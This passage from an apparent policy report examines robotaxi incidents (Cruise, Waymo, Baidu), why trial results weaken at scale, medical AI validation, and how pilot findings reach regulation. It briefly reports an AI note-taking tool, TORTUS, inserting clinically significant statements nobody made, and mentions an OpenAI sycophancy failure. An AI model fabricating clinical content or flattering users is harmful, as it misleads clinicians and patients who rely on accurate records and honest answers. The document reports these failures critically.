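This failure required an unusual chain of events. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so even a long road test could easily have missed it. Engineers might have found it more cheaply by simulating collisions in which the sensors register the wrong point of impact.

People at Cruise noticed the failure soon after it happened. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood behind the car. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met its regulators the next day, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

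The process broke down when Cruise reported the incident. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed officials ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car then moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel concludes instead that Cruise played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. Cruise staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself". Cruise and General Motors commissioned this investigation, the lawyers did not interview the regulators, and a forensic check could not establish which video the DMV saw. In both accounts, nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging at that meeting.

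The video played properly at only one of the first day's meetings, the one with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They spotted the second movement and asked to see it again up to half a dozen times. Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. The company had to report the accident to NHTSA after one, ten and 30 days, and only the 30-day report mentioned the dragging. It had left the reports mainly to a paralegal.

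On 24 October the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV found that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, but let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car still. It never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

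The lesson therefore met the fourth condition, but only because the DMV heard about the dragging from someone other than Cruise. If Cruise had dealt with only one regulator, the omission might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

The 2026 rules only partly reduce this dependence. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the manufacturer must pass it to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. The police do not have to send a copy, and according to the California State Assembly briefing, it is unclear how they could check whether the notice had arrived.

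### Waymo's 270 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, estimated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths would require about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years.

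Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Chance can't explain a difference this large. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which would mean about 200 injuries over the distance Waymo has covered. Deaths are much rarer, and human drivers would cause only about three over that distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths about 44 per cent of the time. Waymo's injury record makes a lower death rate likely, but Waymo has driven too few miles for anyone to measure that rate directly.

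Given the same injury rate for human drivers, a car that injured people ten times as often would still have about a 68 per cent chance of completing California's required 50,000 miles of testing without injuring anyone. The test can reveal whether a car regularly gets stuck or brakes for shadows, but evidence about injuries has to come from much wider use.

### Failures that injury rates miss

Waymo's cars can cause serious trouble even with an excellent injury record. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark signals better.

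A test with a few cars could have shown that they hesitated at dark signals, but not what happens when hundreds need help at once and the company has too few people to answer. The DMV had been learning about cars getting stuck only from social media and the news. Companies must now report whether several of their cars stopped at once and answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. A separate law will let authorities impose fines from 2028 if robotaxis obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

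Driverless cars also had problems on freeways. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but the DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because the cars could have hit road workers. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and the company had taken corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), but those steps evidently did not fix the problem.

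Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in the rest of the country. Freeway rides had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose between suspending the whole service and relying on Waymo to limit itself. A regulator that can restrict one kind of road is more likely to act on early evidence, because a restriction based on a mistaken warning does less harm.

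By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). A recall creates a public description of the defect that competitors can compare with their own cars. It does not always take cars off the road, since a company can often correct the software remotely.

### China's pilots

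China's central government has let each city decide how to regulate robotaxis, so the rules vary widely, according to Carscoops. The largest service, Baidu's Apollo Go, has its main Chinese base in Wuhan, where it operates across 3,000 square kilometres. By mid-2026 its cars had travelled more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a driver, according to Baidu's results as reported by the Chinese financial news site FintecDaily.

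In November 2023 the industry ministry and three other ministries added a national pilot for production vehicles with advanced automated driving. Each carmaker applied jointly with the organisation that would operate the vehicles, and needed the host city's support. In June 2024 the ministries chose nine partnerships. They included large manufacturers such as BYD and SAIC, and most were in leading cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The pilot has separate stages for approving a vehicle and for letting it onto roads in a limited area, and the authorities can suspend a participant. As with the AI pilot zones, the selection favours strong companies and capable cities.

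China publishes no crash-by-crash record comparable to NHTSA's, so outsiders depend on police notices, company statements, passengers' videos and the press. In November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026). He may be right, but without published crash reports and a comparison group, outsiders cannot test the figure as they can Waymo's.

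### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's roughly 1,000 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stopped, and the disruption lasted around two hours. Police began to receive calls about cars blocking the roads at 8.57 p.m. They reported no injuries and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026). CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* links at least three road accidents to the outage.

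The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were, following a "minimal risk" procedure, according to a July article on the Chinese news site iFeng. Some stopped on ring roads, where other drivers hit them from behind. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before the police got him out, and the emergency buttons in the cars brought no effective help.

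Stopping is sensible when a single car loses its connection on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a fast road or when a shared fault stops 100 cars at once. The Cruise car was also following a procedure meant to reduce risk when it dragged the pedestrian. Companies therefore need to test these rarely used emergency procedures as thoroughly as ordinary driving.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and a city transport official promised to publish the results of an investigation. At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that the central government had stopped issuing new permits. Companies could not add cars, start pilots or enter new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The public learned of the decision from unnamed sources. Reuters could not confirm it at the time, and the ministries did not respond to questions.

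This was at least the second time regulators had paused new permits after an incident involving Baidu, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). CarExpert describes a similar stoppage in late 2024. If the same weakness caused both, the authorities had a warning more than a year before Wuhan, but there is too little public information to tell.

*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that permits had resumed by late July. In August Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan, mostly avoiding the crowded centre. Using simpler roads protects the public while Baidu checks its repairs, but is also less likely to reveal whether the repairs work everywhere. In September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not published the cause of the failure or explained what it had changed.

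### Before and after expansion

The table sets out when each failure appeared and how people outside the company found out.

| Failure | Stage | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai car shuts down and crashes, 2021 | Testing, with three cars in the recall | Crash report and public recall |
| Robotaxis block San Francisco streets, by January 2023 | Before the CPUC approved wider commercial service | Emergency calls and social media |
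| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | Two months after approval of round-the-clock service | DMV heard from another agency, then published its order |
| Waymo cars stop in a power cut, December 2025 | Large commercial service | Emergency dispatchers and the press |
| Waymo cars enter construction closures, 2026 | Commercial service on freeways | DMV order, which became public six days later |
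| Apollo Go cars stop in Wuhan, March 2026 | About 1,000 cars in the city | Passengers, police and the press |

The early stages exposed a software error in a single car and a tendency to block traffic, both of which could show up in a small fleet. The later failures depended on a rare accident, a new type of road, or many cars needing help at once. Requiring a few thousand more test miles for a permit would probably not have revealed most of these later failures. A smaller fleet at the time of the Wuhan stoppage would have blocked fewer roads.

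In both countries, outsiders noticed the mass stoppages almost immediately, since 100 cars stopped in the middle of the road are easy to see. The public later learned more about the Cruise accident than about the Baidu stoppage. Anyone can read Exponent's explanation of the Cruise accident, although Cruise blacked out parts of it, so other companies can check whether their own cars might confuse a frontal collision with a side one. Baidu's competitors know that its cars lost their connection and stopped, but not what broke the connection or why the emergency buttons failed.

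## Do trial results hold when a programme expands?

Some robotaxi faults appeared only after companies expanded fleets that had done well in testing. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which the benefits of a successful programme often shrink when it expands. In China, the average effect of a policy on growth was 74 per cent smaller in the rest of the country after national rollout than in the trial sites.

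### Four parts of the gap

A programme may do worse after a trial because it reaches different sites, people put less effort into it, the intervention has changed, or wide use has effects that a small trial can't have. Changing one thing at a time is one way to separate these causes.

Suppose a health service tests an AI tool that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of medicines. The invented figures below show how many harmful errors the tool prevents per 10,000 prescriptions.

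| Conditions | Errors prevented | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Trial clinics | 20 | – |
| Ordinary clinics, with the same support | 15 | 5 (sites) |
| Without the pharmacist who followed up warnings during the trial | 12 | 3 (effort) |
| With a cheaper version that can't read laboratory results | 10 | 2 (changed intervention) |
| In every clinic at once, so that the advice line for doctors is overloaded | 8 | 2 (scale) |

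The gap between the trial and full use is the sum of the four losses:

gap = sites + effort + changed intervention + scale = 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12

Any of these terms can be negative. For example, a developer that sees millions of prescriptions may improve its tool faster, which would make the scale term a gain.

How the loss is split among its causes can also depend on the order of the steps. If the trial clinics have such good records that the pharmacist prevents only one extra error there, removing the pharmacist first would attribute one error to effort and seven to sites. The total loss would still be 12. An official who wants to reduce the loss therefore needs to know how the causes interact. Better site selection will not help with a cheaper product or an overloaded advice line.

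### Early and late energy-saving sites

The best evidence on how sites affect trial results comes from Opower, an American company that writes to households on behalf of their electricity suppliers. Its letters compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Allcott (2015) studied 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households and 58 suppliers, in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. The letters were much the same everywhere, so most of the variation in results probably came from differences between the places and their residents.

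In the first ten trials, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7 per cent, but the average in the next 101 was 1.26 per cent. Allcott also tested whether an analyst with detailed data on half a million households in the first ten trials could have predicted the lower figure. He adjusted for differences between early and later households using two standard methods, which overestimated the later savings by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

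Adjusting for electric heating made the forecast worse. About 36 per cent of homes at the later sites had electric heating, compared with 12 per cent at the early ones, and such homes saved about one percentage point more. The adjustment therefore raised the forecast by about 0.24 percentage points (0.24 × 0.98), although actual savings fell. The later sites also differed in ways that the household data did not capture.

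Allcott found several reasons why the early results were misleading. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Many suppliers began with the households that used the most electricity, which could save more. Suppliers owned by private investors tended to join later, and their customers saved less. Starting with the most responsive customers is a sensible use of a limited budget, as Allcott points out, so early results can be misleading even when nobody manipulates a trial.

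The early trials correctly showed that the letters save electricity, but their estimates of how much were inaccurate. Estimated savings across the 111 trials ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 per cent, so even the weakest site saved some electricity.

Selection can have worse consequences when a treatment carries a risk of death. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs. The good results depended partly on the surgeons' skill, which the trials could not pass on to other hospitals.

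### Published trials of nudges

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. Early successes led hundreds of organisations to adopt nudges, but *Scaling Nudges* (2025) notes that later trials gave inconsistent results and that effects at scale were smaller than expected.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. The average nudge increased take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

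Most of this gap lies outside the four parts, because the published results overstated the average effect even in the original settings. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70 per cent of the difference, or roughly five of the 7.3 points. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small trials produce more of these by chance. Suppose a nudge adds two points, and a small trial estimates its effect with a standard error of three points. An estimated increase is then statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if it is about six points or more (1.96 × 3). If journals publish only significant increases, every published estimate from such trials will be at least about three times the true effect.

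Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a researcher who speaks to people in person, whereas a government agency has to send a letter. Switching to a letter changes the intervention, but the study compares two collections of trials and does not follow the same nudges as they expand.

The 2020 version also compared the results with forecasts. Most forecasters overestimated what the nudge units would achieve, but people who worked with nudges predicted the average result almost perfectly. A ministry that wants a realistic forecast may therefore do better to ask people who have run such programmes than to rely on published trials.

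### Kenyan teachers with two employers

A trial in Kenya kept the sites and the written contract the same and changed who ran the programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. They randomly assigned 64 schools to get an extra teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to get one through the government, and 64 to get none. The extra teachers had fixed-term contracts, which were meant to make them work harder because schools could replace those who performed badly.

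After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those in schools without an extra teacher. In the government's schools, the gain was 0.02, which is effectively zero.

These figures depend on an adjustment for the schools' earlier test scores. Without it, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The government's schools happened to start with higher scores, especially in the second grade, so comparing only the final scores overstates their gains. Bold and colleagues checked the random assignment and the tests, found no sign of tampering, and concluded that the adjustment was appropriate. Their case is reasonable, but the headline figures deserve less confidence because they change so much without the adjustment.

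Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between sites explain the gap. Weaker administration may explain part of it. The government's schools received fewer monitoring visits and their teachers waited longer to be paid. Pupils learned less where pay was late.

The national programme also interfered with its own trial. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and the government made them permanent in September 2011, a month before the researchers tested the pupils. The teachers in the trial were not part of that deal, but those working for the government may have expected similar treatment and stopped believing that their jobs depended on performance. World Vision's teachers showed no such effect. A scheme with 64 teachers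 would be unlikely to have prompted a national union to act, so this counts as an effect of scale.

The ministry's national scheme also dropped the training for parents' committees and most of the local control. In the trial, pupils gained most, about 0.4 standard deviations, where the committee was trained to oversee teachers and the teachers received the higher salary. Only 16 schools had this combination, so the estimate is uncertain.

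Similarly, if a vendor's engineers run an AI system during a pilot and a hospital's own IT staff take over afterwards, the pilot has tested the engineers as well as the software.

### Evidence of weaker selection

The selection of trial sites can make a programme look more or less effective than it would be elsewhere. *Meta-Analysis and External Validity* (Gechter, 2019) describes both patterns. In "gold plating", organisations agree to a trial because they already have a very good programme, so the trial overstates what others will achieve. In "substitution bias", places able to host a trial already offer many similar services, so the new programme adds less than it would elsewhere. For example, an AI triage tool might show little benefit in a teaching hospital where nurses already see everyone within ten minutes, yet help a great deal in a hospital with long queues.

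Studies of microcredit (small loans to poor households) offer some contrary evidence. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, combined seven randomised studies and estimated that about 60 per cent of the variation between their results was due to chance. The real differences were moderate, so each study was a reasonable guide to the others. But comparing trial sites with each other can't show how they differ from places without a trial. Gechter and Meager examined that difference by combining randomised trials with observational studies, and found limited bias from the choice of trial sites in microcredit and cash-transfer programmes.

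This is surprising at first, because microcredit trials do not take place at typical lenders. Allcott compared lenders that had joined randomised trials with others in a database of 1,903, and found significant differences in six of eight characteristics, including age, size and costs. But these differences bias a trial's result only if the effect of the loans depends on them. An older lender may be easier for researchers to work with, even if its loans help borrowers no more than a newer lender's. Meager also found that the average effect on household businesses and spending may be negligible. If so, the benefit could not shrink much when a programme expands.

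In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) examined 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 and counted how often each state was among the first to adopt one. California ranked first and the small state of Connecticut ranked near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. After controlling for other characteristics, they found that more urban states were more likely to adopt early, but larger and richer states were not. In China, by contrast, pilot sites were richer than other places in four out of five experiments.

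The difference may come from who chooses the sites and what they stand to gain. Chinese ministries select localities whose leaders can win promotion through a successful trial, and Opower's first customers were suppliers that already wanted to save energy. American states usually pass laws for their own reasons, and no central authority picks one to represent the others. However, DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the policies worked, which limits the comparison. States that go first may still differ from later ones in ways that affect the results, such as public support for the law.

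Voluntary trials of risky products are likely to give biased results. Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, analyses trials in which researchers must find a site willing to try a potentially risky treatment. If sites can partly predict how the treatment will affect them, those that expect to do well are more likely to agree. For example, a hospital that knows its records are poor may decline to test an AI tool, even though its patients would face the greatest danger if the health service later made the tool compulsory.

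### Medical AI in new hospitals

Medical AI can work less well outside the setting where its developer tested it. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched specialists on stored images, with more than 90 per cent sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes it clears). *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a study of 11 clinics in Thailand, in which researchers watched nurses use the system. It rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images as too poor to assess, often because the nurses had no dark room in which to take them. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

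A rejected image could mean a trip to a specialist at another hospital, even for a patient with healthy eyes, though it was not a wrong diagnosis. An accuracy test on stored images could not have revealed this problem. Similarly, the TORTUS guardrail's success in simulated consultations did not predict its result in real ones.

The second case involved wrong predictions. Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, sold hundreds of hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50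 per cent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

At the alert level Michigan used, the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Some of the gap may reflect different definitions of sepsis, or of how early a warning must come to be useful. But a test like this should have come before hospitals adopted the model widely, and no independent team had published results on this scale by then.

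More recent evidence is better. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant and colleagues (2025) checked Google's eye-screening system after 45 sites in southern India had begun using it. American eye doctors reviewed about 1 per cent of the patients' photographs. Where the images were good enough to assess, the system detected 97.0 per cent of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4 per cent of the other patients.

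The study shows that a medical AI system can remain accurate across many clinics in everyday use. But the sites worked with a single eye-care network, Aravind, which had also supplied images for the system's development, so the setting was not entirely new. The sample contained fewer than 150 severe cases, or about three per site. If the system had missed every severe case at one typical site, the overall detection rate would have fallen by only about two percentage points. A multi-site study can therefore report good average results without showing that the system is safe at every site.

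### Failures and clean results

The size of a benefit measured in a trial, such as a 1.7 per cent cut in electricity use, is likely to change from place to place. A failure in a trial also shows that a particular error is possible. If a triage tool ranks a heart attack patient too low in one hospital, other hospitals have a reason to check for the same fault, even if the trial gives little evidence of how often it will occur there.

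A trial without failures supports a much weaker conclusion about other places. Suppose a health service tests an AI tool on 10,000 patients at modern clinics and sees no serious errors. By the rule of three, the error rate at such clinics is probably below 0.03 per cent. But if only 20 per cent of the country's patients attend modern clinics, the national rate is:

0.2 × rate at modern clinics + 0.8 × rate at other clinics

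If the rate at other clinics is 1 per cent, the national rate is at least 0.8 per cent, more than 25 times the limit the trial seemed to establish. A clean result applies elsewhere only if there is good reason to think the other places resemble the trial sites in whatever causes the errors.

Harm can also grow faster than a benefit shrinks. In the earlier example of an AI system that checks prescriptions, an ordinary clinic had twice the trial clinic's rate of mistakes and noticed half as large a share of them. About seven mistakes in 10,000 cases would go unnoticed there, compared with two at the trial clinic, while the system's average benefit might be only a third smaller.

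The asymmetry has limits, because a failure may depend on a condition that other places don't share, such as the mislabelled map in the Cruise accident, or on inexperienced staff in the first week of a trial. A regulator that bans a product everywhere because of one such failure could deprive people of a tool that is safer than the alternative. To judge whether the failure could happen elsewhere, other users need to know what caused it. If a tool fails in a Leeds clinic because a patient's record lists the same medicine under two names, a hospital in Cardiff that knows the cause can check its own records for the same problem.

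## Do the lessons reach the rules?

A hospital in Cardiff can check its records for a fault found in Leeds only if somebody tells it about the fault. A regulator must also hear of the fault before it can change a rule, and then needs the will and the legal power to act.

### Where a finding can get lost

Suppose the teaching hospital in the triage example had counted the nurse's corrections and found that the tool ranked heart attack patients too low when they reported only nausea. The hospital's contract might treat test results as commercially sensitive, so only the vendor would learn about the problem. Many sandboxes, including the FCA's and those in the EU, similarly restrict disclosure.

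Even without a confidentiality clause, there may be no duty to publish a pilot's findings. A hospital could report a finding to a health ministry, which might put it in an annex to an internal report. China's fintech sandbox, for example, has published little about how its tests ended.

Even if the finding reaches officials, each may think another should deal with it. The medical device regulator might treat it as a staffing problem, because an experienced nurse caught every mistake, while the ministry blames a faulty device. Or the regulator might want an outside body to check the tool, but find that the law lets the developer certify it without one.

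Finally, a government may expand a tool regardless of the pilot's results, for example because a minister has already promised it to 200 hospitals. Kenya's government expanded its contract teacher scheme before the trial had results, and California approved round-the-clock robotaxi services despite San Francisco's reports that the cars had blocked streets. Delaying a rollout is politically damaging right away, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and may never become visible.

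Publishing more would help with the first two of these problems, but it would not give a regulator new powers or make a minister break a promise.

### American cities and their own trials

The best evidence on whether governments use trial results comes from American cities. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied 30 cities that had run 73 randomised trials with a national nudge unit. Most of the trials tested a change to a letter or message, such as a clearer reminder to pay a bill. The researchers later asked the 67 city departments involved whether they had adopted what they tested. The departments had done so in about 20 of the 73 cases (27 per cent).

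The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict whether cities adopted a nudge. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, notes that cities adopted 25 per cent of the nudges with a negative estimated effect, meaning that people who got the new message did slightly less of what the city wanted. Some of those estimates were probably negative by chance, and a slightly worse message does little damage. But cities would have adopted far fewer of these nudges if they had chosen them by their results.

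The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent a version of the message before the trial. Cities kept the new wording 67 per cent of the time when a trial reworded an existing message, such as an annual bill, but continued a new message only 12 per cent of the time. A city that already posts a bill will go on using the new template unless somebody changes it back, whereas staff have to organise a new postcard every year.

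New messages can also cost more, but the researchers found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) therefore favour organisational inertia as the explanation. They also found that researchers and practitioners overestimated how far cities would follow the evidence.

If the same is true of safety lessons, an agency is more likely to act on one that fits into its existing work. A ministry that buys AI systems could add "test with patients who report only nausea" to its purchasing checklist in an afternoon. Setting up a new team to monitor the tool would be much harder, even if the evidence for it were stronger. OpenAI made the easier kind of change after the sycophancy failure, adding one more check to its existing launch checks.

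### Brazilian mayors

Officials may also fail to act because they have never heard of the evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They valued studies with larger samples more.

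In the other experiment, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than other municipalities to send such letters. Because the group was chosen at random, the information is the likely cause.

The Brazilian result looks more hopeful than the American one, but the two are compatible. The Brazilian mayors learned something new, whereas the American departments had taken part in the trials and most still did not change their practices. Telling officials about a result can fix their lack of knowledge without overcoming inertia.

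Neither study shows what officials do with a warning. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money. To act on a finding that an AI system fails in understaffed hospitals, a minister would have to spend money or postpone a popular programme, so officials might well be less likely to act on it. But a serious injury attracts far more attention than a reminder letter with disappointing results, as the DMV's quick suspension of Cruise shows.

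### A pilot that needed a new law

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began a pilot to test whether it could "precertify" software developers. The agency would assess how well a company generally designed, tested and monitored its products. A company that met the standard could then launch lower-risk software after a shorter review, or none, and would share data on how the product performed in use. From more than 100 applicants, the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung.

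The idea responded to a real problem, because developers update software far more often than manufacturers redesign artificial hips. But American law generally requires the FDA to judge the device itself, even if the company has good practices. The agency had to run the pilot within an existing approval route for new types of device. In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked what legal authority the agency had for the pilot.

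The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, concluded that the agency could not implement the pilot's approach under its existing powers and that a new approach would require legislation.

This was a good result compared with most sandboxes, because the agency published an unwelcome conclusion and did not expand a scheme it lacked the power to run. But only Congress could act on the conclusion, and the senators had raised the legal question almost four years earlier. Before paying for a pilot, officials could have asked what the statute allowed and which results they would have the power to act on.

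In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a power narrower than precertification, which it did not adopt. The agency can now approve a plan for future changes to a device, called a predetermined change control plan, and the developer can then make those changes without applying again each time.

### From the Airlock to the National Commission

Britain's AI Airlock had a more direct route to people who could change the rules. In September 2025 the MHRA, which runs the Airlock, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new regulatory framework. The Airlock shared its findings with the Commission during its second phase.

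Participants doubted that this would be enough. Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase and found that firms and experts liked the Airlock's methods and felt able to speak openly. Their most consistent concern was that it had yet to produce clearer guidance and policy for the whole system. Some also found the workshops too theoretical or dominated by people with more regulatory expertise. Woodnewton advised the MHRA to prioritise turning the findings into guidance and changing its everyday work. The MHRA accepts the point and calls this step one of the "defining challenges" of the third phase.

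The evaluation came too early to measure uptake from the second phase, which had only just ended. The first phase is more informative, because participants were still waiting for guidance a year after it ended.

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it recommends authorising new AI models in stages. A model would enter use under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as evidence of its safety built up. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's working life, stronger enforcement powers, and a way for the public to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.

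HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission also wants more use of sandboxes by regulators and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records. The table follows three of the Airlock's proposals through the process, and its last column comes from Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

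| Airlock, June 2026 | Commission, September 2026 | Promised next step |
|---|---|---|
| Create legal provisions for change control plans | Let the MHRA authorise planned changes in advance | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
| Update guidance on when software is a medical device | Clarify the definition and revise the risk classes | Consultation starting in 2027 |
| Plan monitoring after sale from the start of development | Monitor AI devices throughout their working life | Airlock's third phase will test methods |

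The match is close, but it does not prove that the Airlock caused the recommendations. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, and many of them wanted the same things. According to HTN, 65 per cent of respondents to its call for evidence thought the system needed to do more on post-market surveillance. The Airlock probably made the case more concrete, because it had examples of real products whose behaviour the existing rules did not fit. The findings that reached the Commission were mostly general, such as the need to keep watching a system after approval, and these are easier to pass on than one product's error rate.

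Some of the promised steps are also weaker than the recommendations. The Airlock recommended statutory provisions on planned changes, but the promised guidance can only explain existing law, not create new powers. On staged authorisation, the government has committed only to "exploring" new pathways. Even if the draft guidance on changes appears on time, it will come 21 months after the end of the first phase, which had already identified the problem.

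### A finding outside the regulator's remit

One Airlock finding shows that the right regulator can learn of a problem and still lack the power to address it. In tests of TORTUS, which drafts notes of consultations, the model added clinically significant statements that nobody had made. The MHRA concluded that a language model's behaviour can take a product beyond its intended purpose without any decision by the developer.

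Whether software counts as a medical device, however, depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. In later guidance on note-taking tools, quoted by HTN, the MHRA states that some products intended solely to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current framework. It advises people who use these products to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment. A developer could therefore sell a tool with the same tendency to add statements, and the MHRA's device rules would not apply as long as the tool's intended purpose stayed within these limits.

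A reasonable argument for the boundary is that if every program that summarised text for a doctor were a medical device, the agency would have to oversee a vast number of ordinary office tools, and hospitals might wait longer for useful ones. The Airlock report recommends that the whole health system find proportionate ways to oversee products outside the device rules. The Commission similarly proposes shared responsibility, with contracts that set out which risks the manufacturer and the hospital must each control. But with responsibility spread this widely, each organisation may assume that another is checking the notes.

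### The EU's chain of reports

EU law requires national authorities to pass on what they learn from AI sandboxes. The national authority writes an exit report for each participant and, starting one year after the sandbox opens, sends an annual report to the AI Office and the AI Board. The annual report must cover incidents and lessons and, where relevant, recommend changes to the AI Act.

The EU AI Act has a stronger design than the FCA's or China's, because Article 57 names who must report, to whom and how often. But the Commission only has to take the annual reports into account "where appropriate", and it does not have to reply to recommendations or explain why it has rejected them. By contrast, the British government responded publicly to each of the National Commission's 44 recommendations, so anyone can check in a year or two which it has carried out.

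If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, its first annual report will not be due until August 2028, eight months after the rules for uses such as recruitment take effect.

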